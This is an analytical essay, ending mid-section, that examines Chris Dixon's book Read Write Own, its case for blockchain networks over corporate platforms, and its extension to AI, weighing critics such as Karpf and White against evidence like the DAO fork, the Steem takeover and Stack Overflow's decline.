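# Chris Dixon's Read Write Own: the case for blockchain networks and its extension to AI

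## What is Read Write Own, and what does it say went wrong with the internet?

*Read Write Own*, subtitled *Building the Next Era of the Internet*, is a book by the American venture capitalist Chris Dixon about who controls the internet and who profits from it. Dixon argues that a handful of companies took over a network that nobody used to own, that the design of their services let them do so, and that services built on blockchains could reverse the takeover. A blockchain is a shared record and program that many computers maintain and change only by rules they jointly enforce. The digital currency Bitcoin runs on one. Random House published the book in January 2024, a little over a year after FTX, a large digital-currency exchange, failed. Dixon said on The Network State Podcast's *Chris Dixon on Read Write Own* (2024) that he wrote it for a smart high-school student, and for relatives and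 policymakers who know blockchains mainly through FTX.

Dixon has a large financial stake in the argument. He founded two startups, sold them to McAfee and eBay, and in 2013 joined the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), where he is a general partner. In 2018 he launched its crypto fund with $350 million. Weiss (2026) reported in *Andreessen Horowitz's crypto arm raises $2.2 billion for fifth venture fund* that the fund had raised a total of $9.8 billion by May 2026, and that many of its early investments followed the book's thesis. Dixon renamed the fund in October 2026, writing in *a16z Frontier* (2026) that it would keep investing in crypto but also back other new technologies. The writer Molly White noted in her Citation Needed review, *Chris Dixon's Read Write Own*, that the book praises several companies a16z has funded and never discloses the funding.

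The book has five parts. The first covers the history of the internet since the early 1990s, and the second explains blockchains and how to build networks on them. In the third, Dixon argues that such networks would treat people better. The fourth covers regulation and the speculation around blockchains, and the last covers possible uses, from social networks and games to finance and artificial intelligence.

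### Why the design of a network matters

Dixon writes at the start of the first chapter that "network design is destiny." He uses the word network for any set of connections between people or things, including email, Instagram, PayPal and Uber. His premise is that how the parts connect, and above all who controls the connections, determines where power and money end up.

Control matters because of network effects, the rise in a service's value to each user as more people use it. Distributing one more copy of a video costs almost nothing, so an internet company gets ahead by having the people others want to reach, rather than by producing more cheaply at scale as a steelmaker does. Dixon offers two formulas for a network's value. Metcalfe's law, named after a co-creator of Ethernet, makes the value proportional to *n*², the square of the number of members, so a network of ten is worth 25 times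 as much as a network of two. Reed's law, from the computer scientist David Reed, has the value grow as 2ⁿ. Taken literally, each new member would double the value of the whole network, which is hard to believe of Facebook and its nearly three billion users. But Dixon needs only the weaker claim that a small lead tends to grow and that anyone who leaves a company's service loses the audience they built there.

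He sorts the older networks into two types. A protocol network, such as email or the web, runs on an open standard that no company owns. Independent developers write the software, and everyone who uses email benefits from its popularity. Dixon explained on The Network State Podcast that people who own a domain name can also leave a hosting company that turns hostile. They decide which machine the name points to, so they can move the site elsewhere and keep the address.

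A corporate network is one that a single company owns and runs, such as Facebook or YouTube. According to a passage in a16z crypto's *16 insights from New York Times bestseller Read Write Own*, the company can change the terms, shut people out or redirect the money at any time. A Twitter user, for example, does not own their username and cannot take it to another network. Dixon grants that central control helps a company add features quickly, attract investors and put its profits back into growth.

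In the book's introduction, Dixon divides the internet's history into eras by the dominant type of network. In the "read era", from about 1990 to 2005, protocol networks let anyone look things up on websites. In the "read-write era", roughly 2006 to 2020, corporate networks let anyone publish to a mass audience. He believes a "read-write-own era" is now beginning, in which the typical service would be a blockchain network, whose core rules run on a blockchain instead of a company's servers. Users could own part of such a service through tokens, which are units of ownership recorded on a blockchain.

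### The attract-extract cycle

Dixon's main criticism of corporate networks is that they attract people first and exploit them later, which he calls the attract-extract cycle in the book. *Why decentralization matters* (Dixon, 2018) had already described this cycle, though not by that name, in more detail than the book's introduction does.

A new platform is worth little because few people are on it, so the company does everything it can to recruit users, as well as developers, businesses and publishers whose products make the platform more useful. Adoption follows an S-curve, slow at first, then steep, then flat. During the steep part, everyone gains from the growth, while the company's power over its users and these outside businesses steadily rises. Once adoption flattens, few new users are left to win, and the easiest way to keep growing is to take more from the people already there,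 by collecting their data and competing with the outside businesses for audiences and profits. Those businesses experience the change as a bait-and-switch. Dixon's examples are Microsoft's treatment of the browser company Netscape, Google's of the review site Yelp, Facebook's of the games maker Zynga, and Twitter's of independent apps for reading tweets.

The book's introduction describes how, in the early 2010s, Facebook and Twitter cut off outside companies that were building apps on their platforms. Dixon writes that almost no startups build on social networks today. When the US Federal Trade Commission and a group of states sued Facebook in 2020, a spokesperson defended such restrictions as standard in the industry and pointed to LinkedIn, Pinterest and Uber. Dixon takes this as confirmation that the problem is the business model, not one badly behaved firm.

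Some people who reject his remedy accept much of this diagnosis. White, who thinks blockchains are a poor solution to almost every problem, recognizes the pattern in Citation Needed and says only that she prefers the writer Cory Doctorow's term for it, "enshittification". Dixon's claim that every platform follows this pattern is less secure, because he supports it with selected cases. In 2018 he wrote that Apple's and Google's phone operating systems had "behaved better" than other platforms, though the companies took a 30 percent fee and rejected apps for seemingly arbitrary reasons. By 2024 he counted Apple among the offenders, but its top fee was still 30 percent, so that fee, at least, had not risen as the pattern would predict.

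### Take rates and concentration

Dixon measures how much the companies extract by their take rate, the share of the money passing through a network that its operator keeps. App stores charge up to 30 percent, which he puts at more than ten times the norm in the payment industry. App stores do, however, more than process payments. YouTube keeps 45 percent, which he sometimes rounds to half in interviews. He puts the rate for nearly all the other big social networks at or near 100 percent, because they keep the advertising money. Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, TikTok and Twitter together take in about $150 billion a year, and he complains that most of it goes to the companies rather than to the people whose posts and videos draw the audience.

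In *Read Write Own, Reviewed*, the political scientist Dave Karpf accepts the complaint about app stores but finds the 100 percent take rate meaningless. He compares a take rate to the rake in a poker game, a cut the house takes from a transaction between other people. But Facebook's users do not pay one another. The company gives them a free service, sells advertising to pay for it and keeps the proceeds. Listing the rates together, with two low ones Karpf reports from the book, lets the reader see what each is a percentage of.

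| Service | Operator's share | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, TikTok | about 100% | advertising revenue |
| YouTube | 45% | advertising revenue, shared with video makers |
| Apple and Google app stores | up to 30% | payments that customers make in apps |
| Substack | 10% | subscriptions that readers pay to writers |
| OpenSea | 2.5% | sales of digital collectibles between users |

Karpf is right that these figures aren't comparable. A cut of what a customer pays an app maker is different from a company's own advertising sales, and the second figure also ignores what Facebook spends on providing its service to users. The objection undermines Dixon's most dramatic number, but not the comparison between YouTube and its closest rivals. They all sell advertising around material that other people make, and by Dixon's account only YouTube passes on a large part of the money. Karpf adds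 that a16z has invested in both Substack and OpenSea, the two companies whose rates Dixon approves of.

To show how concentrated the internet has become, Dixon reports that the top 1 percent of social networks have 95 percent of social traffic on the web and 86 percent of social app use on phones. The top 1 percent of search engines have 97 percent of search traffic, and the top 1 percent of shopping sites have 57 percent of shopping traffic. Outside China, Apple and Google hold more than 95 percent of the market for mobile app stores. Over a decade, the five biggest technology companies grew from about 25 percent to nearly 50 percent of the value of the Nasdaq-100, an index of large, mostly technology companies.

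The app-store figure is the strongest evidence of concentration, because it covers two firms in a market where developers have almost no alternative. The "top 1 percent" figures depend on how many tiny sites the count includes, and any field with thousands of dead or dormant entrants will look lopsided by that measure. The stock-market figure reflects what investors expect these companies to earn from all their businesses, and it only indirectly measures who controls the internet. Still, few of Dixon's critics dispute that the concentration is real. Karpf and White both say that the big platforms have too much power.

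### How RSS lost to YouTube and Twitter

Dixon argues that protocol networks were good for their users, so he has to explain why people left them. His case study is RSS, an open standard that no company owns. Websites use it to publish feeds of their new posts, and readers use it to follow many sites in one program of their choice. Dixon, who was blogging at the time, recalled on The Network State Podcast that in 2007 and 2008 RSS had as many users as Facebook, Twitter and their competitors combined. He gave no source, but his account of what went wrong doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

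Dixon says RSS fell short in "features and funding". The standard had no place to store information such as usernames, so anyone who wanted an identity on the open web had to buy a domain for about $8 and set it up, while Twitter and Facebook provided a name at the click of a button. Developers discussed creating a nonprofit to hold everyone's names and connections, but nothing of the kind took over.

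Video is the clearest example of the funding problem. Before YouTube appeared in 2005, bloggers who wanted to show a video had to run the hosting software and pay for bandwidth, which was expensive. YouTube hosted videos for free and supplied a snippet of code that made them play on the blogger's own page. Hardly anyone visited youtube.com at first, but as bloggers' videos accumulated there, viewers began going straight to the site. Investors paid for this because the winning company would own the network effect. They had no reason to put billions into an open standard, where no company would own it.

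The economist Tyler Cowen challenged Dixon on this in March 2025, in Conversations with Tyler's *Chris Dixon on Blockchains, AI, and the Future of the Internet*. Cowen said he listens to music on YouTube, where the search is excellent and the recommendations are useful, and asked why he wasn't better off than he had been twenty years earlier. Dixon agreed that the corporate services won because they were better, but his complaint is on behalf of the people who make the music. On the early web, a musician could sell directly to fans, and a thousand fans paying $10 a month would bring in $120,000 a year. He told McKinsey's *Author Talks* that only 14,000 of the roughly eight million artists on Spotify earn $50,000 or more.

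Fees explain little of that gap. Spotify keeps 30 percent, so abolishing its cut would raise what everyone else receives by less than half. Dixon says record labels take a further 60 percent or more. An artist who escaped both cuts would earn much more, but one with a few hundred listeners would still not make a living. So this only partly answers Cowen. Listeners may well be better off, some musicians lose income to intermediaries, and most have small audiences under any arrangement.

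Cowen then asked whether a company with some monopoly profit wouldn't always out-innovate a network that nobody owns. Dixon conceded that decentralized projects are harder to coordinate, but pointed to Linux, the free operating system, which began in disorder and now runs most of the world's servers. He credits composability, which lets anyone reuse existing software in something new. In the 2018 essay he made a similar point with Wikipedia, which started out worse than Microsoft's encyclopedia Encarta and overtook it within a few years. Both are good examples of open communities beating companies, but neither needed a blockchain, which weakens the inference that if open networks can win, blockchains are how they will do it.

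RSS raises the same difficulty. Dixon repeatedly calls it dead, and White answers in Citation Needed that she checks her feed reader several times a day, that much of the podcast industry runs on RSS, and that Dixon's own website has a working feed. Dixon acknowledges in interviews that podcasts still use RSS. But podcasters also have to pay someone to host large files, and podcasting stayed on an open standard without a central owner to cover the bill. Free hosting helps explain why YouTube won in video, but it doesn't show that protocol networks must lose wherever hosting costs money. Dixon's case for blockchains relies on the claim that protocol networks can't compete.

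### What the history leaves out

Karpf has criticized Dixon's three eras in his review and in an earlier essay on Dixon's version of web history. He argues that the years from 1990 to 2005 cover at least three periods, not a single one of open protocols: the internet was closed to commerce until 1995, then came the dot-com boom, and then the crash. AOL and Microsoft dominated the later years, and Microsoft used its control of Windows to destroy Netscape's share of the browser market. After 2005, blogs, Wikipedia and the early YouTube flourished before walled-off platforms became dominant around 2010. White also objects to Dixon's claim that "anyone" could browse the web in the read era, since only about 16 percent of the world's population was online by 2005.

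Dixon's 2018 essay mentions AOL's decline and Microsoft's aggression, but his later scheme leaves both companies out, which makes the first era look more open than it was. This is mostly a flaw in how he tells the history. The attract-extract cycle doesn't depend on particular dates, and Microsoft's campaign against Netscape is a good example of a company turning on a business that depended on its platform.

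Karpf's stronger objection concerns money and public funding. He argues that researchers cooperated on the early protocols because they worked in publicly funded laboratories at a time when nobody could get rich from the protocols. Dixon acknowledges in interviews that the internet came out of government and academia, but he credits its design for its openness. If the lack of a chance to get rich was a large part of the reason, then design alone did not make the internet open. Copying that openness in software might not bring back the cooperation, especially in networks that give everyone a financial stake from the first day.

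### Regulation as a remedy

In the first chapter, Dixon lists regulatory proposals to block acquisitions, break up companies and force them to interoperate, meaning that users could carry their contacts from one network to another. He accepts that some of these could make room for competitors but doubts that they will do enough. Large companies can afford to comply with complicated rules much more easily than startups can, so regulation often protects the companies it is aimed at. His example, in the McKinsey interview, is the European Union's privacy law, the GDPR, which he calls a huge benefit to Facebook and Google because they employ thousands of people to deal with it. He also argues that lawmakers wrongly treat the internet like the telephone network, whose cables are hard to rebuild, when new software can spread across the internet whenever people have a reason to adopt it. He thinks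 the better long-term answer is to build networks that cannot concentrate power.

Compliance costs are a fair worry about privacy rules that apply to every firm, but a much weaker objection to antitrust law, which falls on dominant firms. Karpf's history weakens Dixon's case most on antitrust. In his account, a settlement with the US Justice Department kept IBM largely out of software, which gave Microsoft its opening. He says antitrust enforcement later slowed Microsoft down, until the Bush administration stopped pursuing the case in 2001, and within a decade a few giants were buying up their potential competitors. Karpf admits that he is simplifying, but if he is roughly right, the startups that Dixon relies on to check the giants owed some of their chances to the government. Startups can also be bought by the companies they might have challenged. Dixon himself invested in Oculus, a maker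 of virtual-reality headsets, and Facebook bought it.

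## How could a blockchain make promises that a company cannot?

The networks Dixon wants to build depend on the claim, made in the book's introduction, that blockchains are computers that can "establish inviolable rules in software". Such rules would let a service promise users that it won't turn against them later. Dixon (2020), in *What is Blockchain*, had already given Bitcoin as the most famous example, because its software limits the supply to 21 million coins. A company could announce the same limit, but few people would trust it, since companies change their policies.

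### How a blockchain runs a program

Suppose Alice wants to pay Bob on Ethereum, the first blockchain to support general-purpose programs. Her wallet software holds a private key, which is a secret number, and uses it to sign a message ordering the payment. Anyone can check the signature, but only someone with the key can produce it. The wallet sends the message to Ethereum's nodes, the many computers that run its software, and they check that the signature is valid and that Alice has the money.

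The nodes also have to agree on the order of transactions, because Alice might try to send the same coins to two people. In Bitcoin, computers called miners race to solve a puzzle that takes a lot of computing power, and the winner adds the next batch of transactions, called a block. Ethereum worked this way until 2022. Now the people who propose and approve its blocks must deposit ether, its currency, and they lose part of the deposit if they sign two conflicting versions of the record.

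Every node then applies the same rules, *F*, to the current record of balances and programs, *S*, and the new block, *T*, to compute the next record, *S′ = F(S, T)*. If a node's owner has altered *F*, it gets a different answer, which the other nodes ignore. Someone who controlled most of the mining power or deposits could delay other people's transactions or reverse recent ones. But they couldn't spend Alice's money without her key, because the other nodes would reject any block containing that transaction.

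A smart contract is a program stored in this shared record. When someone sends it a transaction, every node runs its code and gets the same result. The contract can also hold money and pay it out only as the code specifies. Dixon wrote in 2020 that such a program would keep its commitments even if everyone who created it disappeared, although somebody would still have to run the nodes.

On an ordinary server, whoever owns the machine can replace the software. Dixon believes a blockchain reverses this, so that the software governs the machines. This isn't literally true, because people own all the nodes and choose what to run on them. Dixon's lecture slides, *Crypto & Blockchains Overview*, more carefully call the guarantees "game-theoretic". An owner who switches to different rules alone drops out of the network and gains nothing, so each owner has a reason to keep the current rules as long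 as the others do. The promise therefore depends on how hard it is to get owners to switch together, which a large enough group can sometimes do.

### What tokens and treasuries add

Dixon presents blockchain networks as combining the two older designs. They would keep the open access and low fees of protocol networks but also have money for growth, as corporate networks do and RSS did not. A smart contract can hold a treasury, and Dixon told Cowen on Conversations with Tyler that the code could use it for subsidies like the ones YouTube offered.

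Tokens fill a network's treasury. The founders create a supply of tokens, set some aside, and sell or give the rest to investors, developers and early users, which gives them a reason to join before the service is useful. In an excerpt published by a16z crypto, Dixon compares this to founding a city on empty land. The planners grant plots to attract residents, the tax base grows, and the taxes pay for streets and parks. A favorable review in the newsletter Blockworks likewise credits tokens with making blockchain networks economically viable in a way that email and the web never were.

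Treasury tokens can fund a blockchain network only if buyers expect the network to be valuable later, and people who buy for that reason have much the same motive to raise fees as a company's shareholders. Dixon's argument therefore depends on the network's rules to restrain them.

Dixon's argument for composability also depends on the rules. Developers on a blockchain can copy one another's code, and they can also build new apps that directly use a running contract and the money and records it holds. Dixon likens the effect to compound interest, since each finished piece becomes a part of later ones. But developers can safely rely on composability only if nobody can withdraw the parts they build on, as Twitter did when it cut off outside apps.

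### A marketplace with a 2.5 percent fee

If sellers on a marketplace make $1,000 of sales and the fee is 2.5 percent, the operator receives $25 and the sellers keep $975. If a company runs the marketplace, it can raise the fee to 30 percent without anyone else's agreement once sellers depend on it. On the same sales, the company would then receive $300 and the sellers would keep $700.

Now suppose the fee is set in a smart contract that has no function for changing it. Every node will keep deducting $25, whatever the founders want. Sellers would end up paying more only if one of four things happened.

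| Route to a higher charge | Who has to act | What sellers can do |
|---|---|---|
| Upgrade key | Whoever holds a key that can replace the contract's code | Leave, if they notice in time |
| Token vote | Holders of most of the tokens voted, if the contract lets them set the fee | Vote, if they own tokens, or leave |
| Fork | Most of the people who run the blockchain, and the businesses that rely on it | Stay on the old version, if enough others do |
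| Website surcharge | The owner of the website through which sellers reach the contract | Use another website |

The surcharge is the easiest of these. If the website adds 5 percent, sellers pay $75 in total and keep $925, though the contract hasn't changed. Because the contract is open to everyone, a rival can build a site without the surcharge. But if all the buyers browse the first site, its owner has a network effect too, and sellers may pay the surcharge anyway. Sellers also pay the blockchain's operators to process each transaction, and the contract doesn't control that charge. Dixon said in 2025 that the charge had fallen to about a penny on newer networks.

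An upgrade key gives its holder nearly the power that the company had. Developers usually add one by splitting the program in two. A "proxy" contract keeps a permanent address, holds the money, and forwards each request to a second contract that contains the rules. The keyholder can change the rules by pointing the proxy to a different second contract. *Immutable in Principle, Upgradeable by Design* (2024) reports that only 3 percent of 44 million contracts are upgradeable proxies. Few keyholders seem to use the power. *Demystifying the Characteristics for Smart Contract Upgrades* (2024) reports that only 583 of 32,186 proxies, or 1.81 percent, had ever changed their rules.

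Those figures are less reassuring than they look because they count an abandoned experiment the same as a contract holding a large sum of money. *A Large-Scale Exploratory Study on the Proxy Pattern in Ethereum* (2025) groups proxies by the context in which developers use them, and upgradeable ones appear in 32.2 percent of those contexts. A seller would have to check the particular contract or trust someone who has.

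### Inviolable rules or a constitution?

White objects in Citation Needed that blockchains "can and regularly do change their code". She points out that Dixon himself describes communities agreeing on software changes. She adds that a small group can take control of a community's decisions, so "community consensus" doesn't always protect each member.

The book's chapter on governance gives a partial answer. Dixon compares the rules of a blockchain network to a constitution and accepts that people will argue about what it should contain. Countries amend their constitutions, but a president normally can't do it alone. On this reading, the promise is that no single owner can change the rules alone, which is easier to defend than a promise of "inviolable rules". But Dixon doesn't settle on this reading, since he also writes of "immutable software" in the same passage.

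*Constitutions and Blockchains* (2020) notes that some constitutions are harder to amend than others and that blockchains compete partly on how easily users can leave. When a dispute breaks out, we can therefore judge the promise by how many people had to agree to the change and whether those who objected could leave with their property.

### Ethereum rewrites a theft

The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a smart contract on Ethereum. Its name stood for "decentralized autonomous organization", now the general term for a group that governs a blockchain project by token vote. On June 17, 2016, an attacker took roughly a third of the money the fund had raised, according to LexBlog. DAO Wiki's *How-To withdraw funds from the withdrawal contract* puts the loss at about $50 million and attributes it to a "recursive call" flaw. The contract's code sent out a withdrawal before it updated the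 balance, and the nodes ran that code exactly as written, so the attacker's program could request the same money again before the first request had finished.

Ethereum's developers proposed a fork that would undo the theft. In *To fork or not to fork*, Wilcke (2016) wrote that no single body could make that decision, including the Ethereum Foundation, the nonprofit behind the software. Holders of ether could vote in an online poll that weighted each vote by the amount of ether held. Osterrieder (2025) reports that 87 percent of the weighted vote was for the fork, but that only about 5.5 percent of holders took part.

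Buterin (2016), in *Hard Fork Completed*, described the July 20 fork as an "irregular state change" that moved about 12 million ether into a recovery contract, where investors could exchange 100 DAO tokens for one ether. Some of that ether came from friendly hackers, who had used the same flaw to withdraw it before the thief could. About 85 percent of miners adopted the new version. Fortune (2016) called the fork "essentially rewriting the Ethereum transaction ledger".

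Those who objected kept running the original chain, which became Ethereum Classic, and declared their support for its "immutability". Everyone who had owned ether before the split now had coins on both chains. But the new chain had an advantage, because Buterin (2016) announced in *Onward from the Hard Fork* that the foundation would put its resources into it.

The fork directly refutes the claim that a blockchain's rules are "inviolable." The most basic rule is that money moves only as the code allows, and here people agreed to move it because they disliked the result. The fork is easier to defend as a constitutional amendment. Thousands of strangers had to install new software, and the dissenters kept their coins and their chain. A few developers wrote the proposal and few holders voted, but no one could force a miner to accept it.

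### Steem changes hands

Steemit, a social network that pays people in tokens for their posts, runs on the Steem blockchain and is close to the kind of service Dixon hopes for. Twenty elected "witnesses" control the blockchain's rules. *Comparison of Decentralization in DPoS and PoW Blockchains* (2020) explains that each vote counts in proportion to the tokens behind it. If Bob has $100 of locked tokens and also votes on behalf of Alice, who has another $100, his vote has a weight of $200. Each account could support up to thirty candidates at full weight, so the largest bloc could win all twenty seats. A year before the takeover, *Incentivized Blockchain-based Social Media Platforms* (2019) warned that a few big shareholders might already control the witnesses.

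In February 2020 the entrepreneur Justin Sun acquired 30 percent of the tokens, according to *SoK* (2024), a survey of attacks on DAOs. The witnesses froze them. Sun then replaced the witnesses with the help of three exchanges, Binance, Huobi and Poloniex, which voted with tokens their customers had deposited. His opponents copied the blockchain in March, left his tokens out of the copy and carried on under the name Hive.

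Both sides broke the kind of promise Dixon describes. The witnesses froze property that Sun had bought, and the exchanges used other people's property to help decide an election. Neither change was hard to arrange, since twenty witnesses imposed the freeze, and one investor and three companies overturned it. But users could still leave, and those who moved to Hive took their posts and balances with them, which Twitter users cannot do if they are unhappy with a new owner.

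### OpenSea stops enforcing royalties

Many artists who sell digital collectibles on blockchains ask for a royalty, such as 5 percent of the price, each time a buyer resells one. Most of these royalties were not automatic, though promoters often described them that way. A collectible's contract records each transfer, but it generally can't distinguish a sale from a gift or determine the price. So the usual technical standard lets an artist publish a royalty rate but leaves payment to marketplaces.

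OpenSea, one of the largest of those marketplaces, lost traders to rivals that made royalties optional. In August 2023 it announced that it would stop enforcing them. Dixon, whose firm had invested in OpenSea, nevertheless calls royalties "non-negotiable", according to the notes to Unchained's *A16z Crypto's Chris Dixon on How Blockchains Can Save the Internet*.

Dixon could reasonably say that no blockchain commitment failed here. The royalty depended on a company's policy, and the company changed it, as his theory predicts. But the episode shows how easily people mistake a website's policy for a rule in the code. It also complicates his faith that the ability to leave protects people. Traders could take their collectibles to any marketplace, and they chose the ones that didn't pay the artists. Open access kept fees low for buyers and sellers, but the creators Dixon wants to help earned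 less.

### Who holds the votes

Many projects let token holders vote on their contracts, so the value of the promise depends on who those holders are. *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) examined 48 active DAOs with large treasuries on Ethereum, using data from September 2025. In 39 of them, or 81 percent, the ten largest holders had more than half the voting power. Thirty-six required holders to register before voting, and on average only 21 percent of the eligible tokens in those DAOs were registered. Nineteen of the 48 set no limit on creating new tokens, whereas Bitcoin caps its supply at 21 million.

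Counting accounts is an imperfect way to count people, because one person can control several accounts and an exchange's account can hold tokens for thousands of customers. Ten holders are also more than the one chief executive who, according to Dixon, makes all the rules on a corporate network. But that would not reassure sellers in the imaginary marketplace much if all ten holders profited from a higher fee.

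In 2020, Dixon used Compound, a lending service, as an example of a credible commitment to neutral, low-fee lending. Compound's token holders can hand their votes to delegates. Messias and Ide (2025), in *Fairness in Token Delegation*, found that 13 delegates held half of the delegated votes in Compound, and that the delegate chosen by the most accounts belonged to a16z, Dixon's own firm. Sixteen delegates held half in Uniswap, a service for trading tokens, and a single delegate held half in ENS, which sells blockchain domain names. Compound's users are therefore relying partly on the restraint of a few large investors, including a16z, though the findings don't show that any of them has abused the power.

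When few token holders vote, an attacker needs fewer tokens to take control. In 2021, according to *SoK*, an attacker bought 4 percent of Yuan Finance's tokens and used them to pass a proposal that handed over control of the project. Exchanges could do the same with tokens they already hold. *Slaying the Dragon* (2025) notes that exchanges have never voted with their DAO tokens, but Steem shows that they abstain by choice. Binance registered to vote in Uniswap in 2022 and backed out after a public outcry, saying the registration had been a mistake.

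Some DAOs require voters to lock up their tokens, so that an attacker can't buy votes and sell them again right away. Pahari and colleagues found that none of the DAOs with this rule had suffered such an attack. But the maximum lock at Curve, another trading service, is four years, and many holders would rather give up their votes to an intermediary that locks the tokens for them. One intermediary, Convex, now controls 53 percent of Curve's voting power.

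### When the promise holds

The seller in the example can rely on the 2.5 percent fee if it is written into the smart contract, nobody holds a key to replace the code, token holders cannot vote to change the fee, and the underlying blockchain is too widely used for its operators to fork it over one marketplace's fee. No company can offer the same assurance, since even a legal contract with a company depends on the seller's ability to sue. If the rules allow upgrades or votes, a compulsory delay before any change takes effect would at least give sellers time to leave.

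The same features that make the fee secure would stop anyone from repairing a flaw like the one in The DAO. That tradeoff is reasonable for a short program that holds money and deducts a percentage, but much less reasonable for a social network, which has to fight new kinds of spam, change its features and decide what to remove. Dixon wrote in 2020 that code could guarantee users "due process" before a network bans them. A contract can require a vote or a waiting period, but someone still has to judge whether a post was harassment, and users have to trust whoever does.

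## How does Dixon carry the argument over to AI?

Dixon bases his case about AI on a complaint he makes throughout the book, that a few companies are gaining control of the internet. At the end of the introduction, he writes that AI will probably speed this up because it favors companies with plenty of capital and data, and he offers blockchains as the most credible counterweight. He returns to AI in a late chapter on promising applications, where one section proposes a "new economic covenant for creators" and another deals with deepfakes, fabricated images, recordings and videos that pass for real ones. The two sections fill only about ten pages, and he has since developed them in essays and interviews.

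Dixon told McKinsey that he is "very pro AI" but considers it a strongly centralizing technology. Few companies can afford the enormous quantities of chips and data needed to train a leading model. Dixon expects most people to end up going to those few companies for answers.

In the rest of the book, companies gain power because users who leave lose their friends or audience, but someone who switches chatbots loses neither. In *AI, Crypto, and Building the Next Internet with a16z's Chris Dixon*, George and Dixon (2025) agreed that chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude don't seem to have the kind of network effects that protect Facebook. A month later, Dixon told Cowen on Conversations with Tyler that the underlying models might become a commodity because the tricks for training them spread. He was impressed that DeepSeek, a Chinese company with roughly 150 people, had become competitive so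 quickly.

He also told Cowen that, by his rough estimate, startups captured about 90 percent of the new stock-market value that the internet created, while established companies captured about 90 percent of the value that smartphones created. As a startup investor, he fears that AI will resemble smartphones, though he added that consumers might benefit anyway.

If AI does concentrate power, the main cause is probably the cost of chips and data. That weakens the link to blockchains, because their special ability, on Dixon's account, is to guarantee commitments such as a low fee, which doesn't make chips cheaper. To counter this concentration, blockchains would also have to do something else, such as get AI companies to pay for data or help small companies pool their computers.

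### The economic covenant

Dixon uses the term "economic covenant" for an unwritten bargain between websites and the companies that send them visitors. Google copies a site's pages, indexes them and shows a snippet in its search results. In return, the site gets visitors, to whom it can show advertisements or sell subscriptions. Dixon thinks the bargain has favored Google, since a site can opt out of the index only by giving up most of its business. On the whole the bargain held, although Google has sometimes shown the answer itself, as with song lyrics, Wikipedia and travel sites, a practice called one-boxing.

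An AI system that answers a question directly removes the reason to visit a website. Suppose a recipe site gets 100,000 visits a month from search and earns $1,000 from advertising, or $10 per thousand visits. If AI answers satisfy three-quarters of those readers, the site earns only $250, but testing new recipes costs as much as before. The AI companies still need somebody to test recipes, but none of them has much reason to pay for work that its competitors can also read.

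Dixon concedes that the direct answer is probably better for the user. He worries about what happens after several years, when three to five AI systems receive the traffic that used to reach the rest of the web. He compares the result to American television in the 1970s, when there were four channels. A new blog, like the one that started his own career, would have no way to find readers. When Cowen asked what a magazine such as *The Atlantic* should do, Dixon replied that a single publisher can't do much about a structural problem. He expects cheap automated content and distinctly human work to survive, and everything in between to do poorly.

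Dixon describes two ways the web might adapt, and dislikes both. Sites could put their pages behind paywalls, or AI companies could pay for material of their own. In the book he says the second is already happening in "content farms", buildings full of workers who produce material to order for AI training. White checked the two articles Dixon cites and reports in Citation Needed that neither supports this. One mentions only that OpenAI trains its models partly on content from "human A.I. trainers", and the other is about websites that use AI to mass-produce pages for advertising money. AI companies do pay people to produce and label data, so Dixon may be exaggerating something real, but he repeated the claim to McKinsey as an established fact.

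### Stack Overflow as the first casualty

Dixon's main example is Stack Overflow, a site where programmers ask and answer questions. He was an early investor and sat on its board. He says AI companies trained their models on its answers and then sold coding assistants that made the site unnecessary. He told Cowen in March 2025 that its traffic was down by something like 80 percent and called it "the canary in the coal mine."

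This can be checked against Stack Overflow's public database. *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives the number of new questions each month.

| Month | New questions | Compared with November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| March 2014 (the peak) | 207,169 | 90% more |
| November 2022 (ChatGPT's launch) | 109,120 | – |
| December 2024 | 17,915 | 84% fewer |
| December 2025 | 4,166 | 96% fewer |
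| September 2026 | 969 | 99% fewer |

Dixon's guess was about traffic, but it was about right for the decline in questions, which has become much worse since. The true decline may be steeper still, because the database leaves out deleted questions and moderators have had longer to delete the old ones.

The table also shows that the number of questions had fallen by almost half before ChatGPT existed. Huxiu's *Stack Overflow快死了，新提问竟比内测时还少* (2026) attributes part of the decline to strict moderation from 2014 onward, when the site closed or marked down nearly half of new users' questions. AI is the most likely explanation for the collapse since 2022. According to Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026), the share of surveyed developers using AI tools rose from 44 percent in 2023 to 79 percent in 2025. But the site was already driving people away, and a more welcoming one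 might have lost them more slowly.

A fall in questions is also different from a fall in visits, since most people who use such a site only read it. Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026) quotes a company executive who makes a similar point in its defense, saying that people now reach the site's knowledge by other routes and that the knowledge is still there. The old answers are, but a question that a programmer puts to an AI leaves no public answer for the next person. The best contributors also seem to be leaving. The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026) describes a University of Auckland study by Kenny Ching, who followed 24,304 contributors for 17 months and found that those with the highest reputations were withdrawing at an accelerating rate.

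Stack Overflow now sells AI companies licenses to its data, which makes up for some of the lost visits for its owner without a blockchain. But the volunteers who wrote the answers were never paid under the covenant. They got recognition from other programmers, which a license fee to the site's owner doesn't replace.

It is harder to judge how far the example extends to the rest of the web, because programmers took up AI early and code is one of the things AI does best. Huxiu also reports that human visits to Wikipedia are falling and that Chegg, an education company, has lost 99 percent of its peak market value. But Chegg's trouble is ordinary competition, since students can use AI instead of paying for its service. Dixon's prediction depends on websites losing clicks when an AI answer appears in place of a link, and none of these figures measures that loss separately.

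### Paying creators

In *Blockchain innovation will put an AI-powered internet back into users' hands*, a December 2024 essay for *Wired*, Dixon claims that blockchains can restore creators' control by enforcing ownership. His example in the interview with George is Story, in which a16z has invested. Story lets people register an image, video or piece of music on a blockchain, along with the terms on which others may use it. The record mirrors a legal agreement under existing copyright law.

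Suppose Alice registers a cartoon character and asks for 10 percent of whatever anyone earns from it. Bob puts the character in a comic that makes $1,000. If he sells it through a contract that applies her terms, Alice receives $100 without negotiating or sending an invoice. A third artist could combine her character with someone else's and pay both creators automatically. This is the composability that Dixon admires in software. He contrasts this with the $100 million that, by his account, OpenAI paid the picture agency Shutterstock. Only large companies can make deals like that, and nobody would send lawyers to negotiate with a single illustrator.

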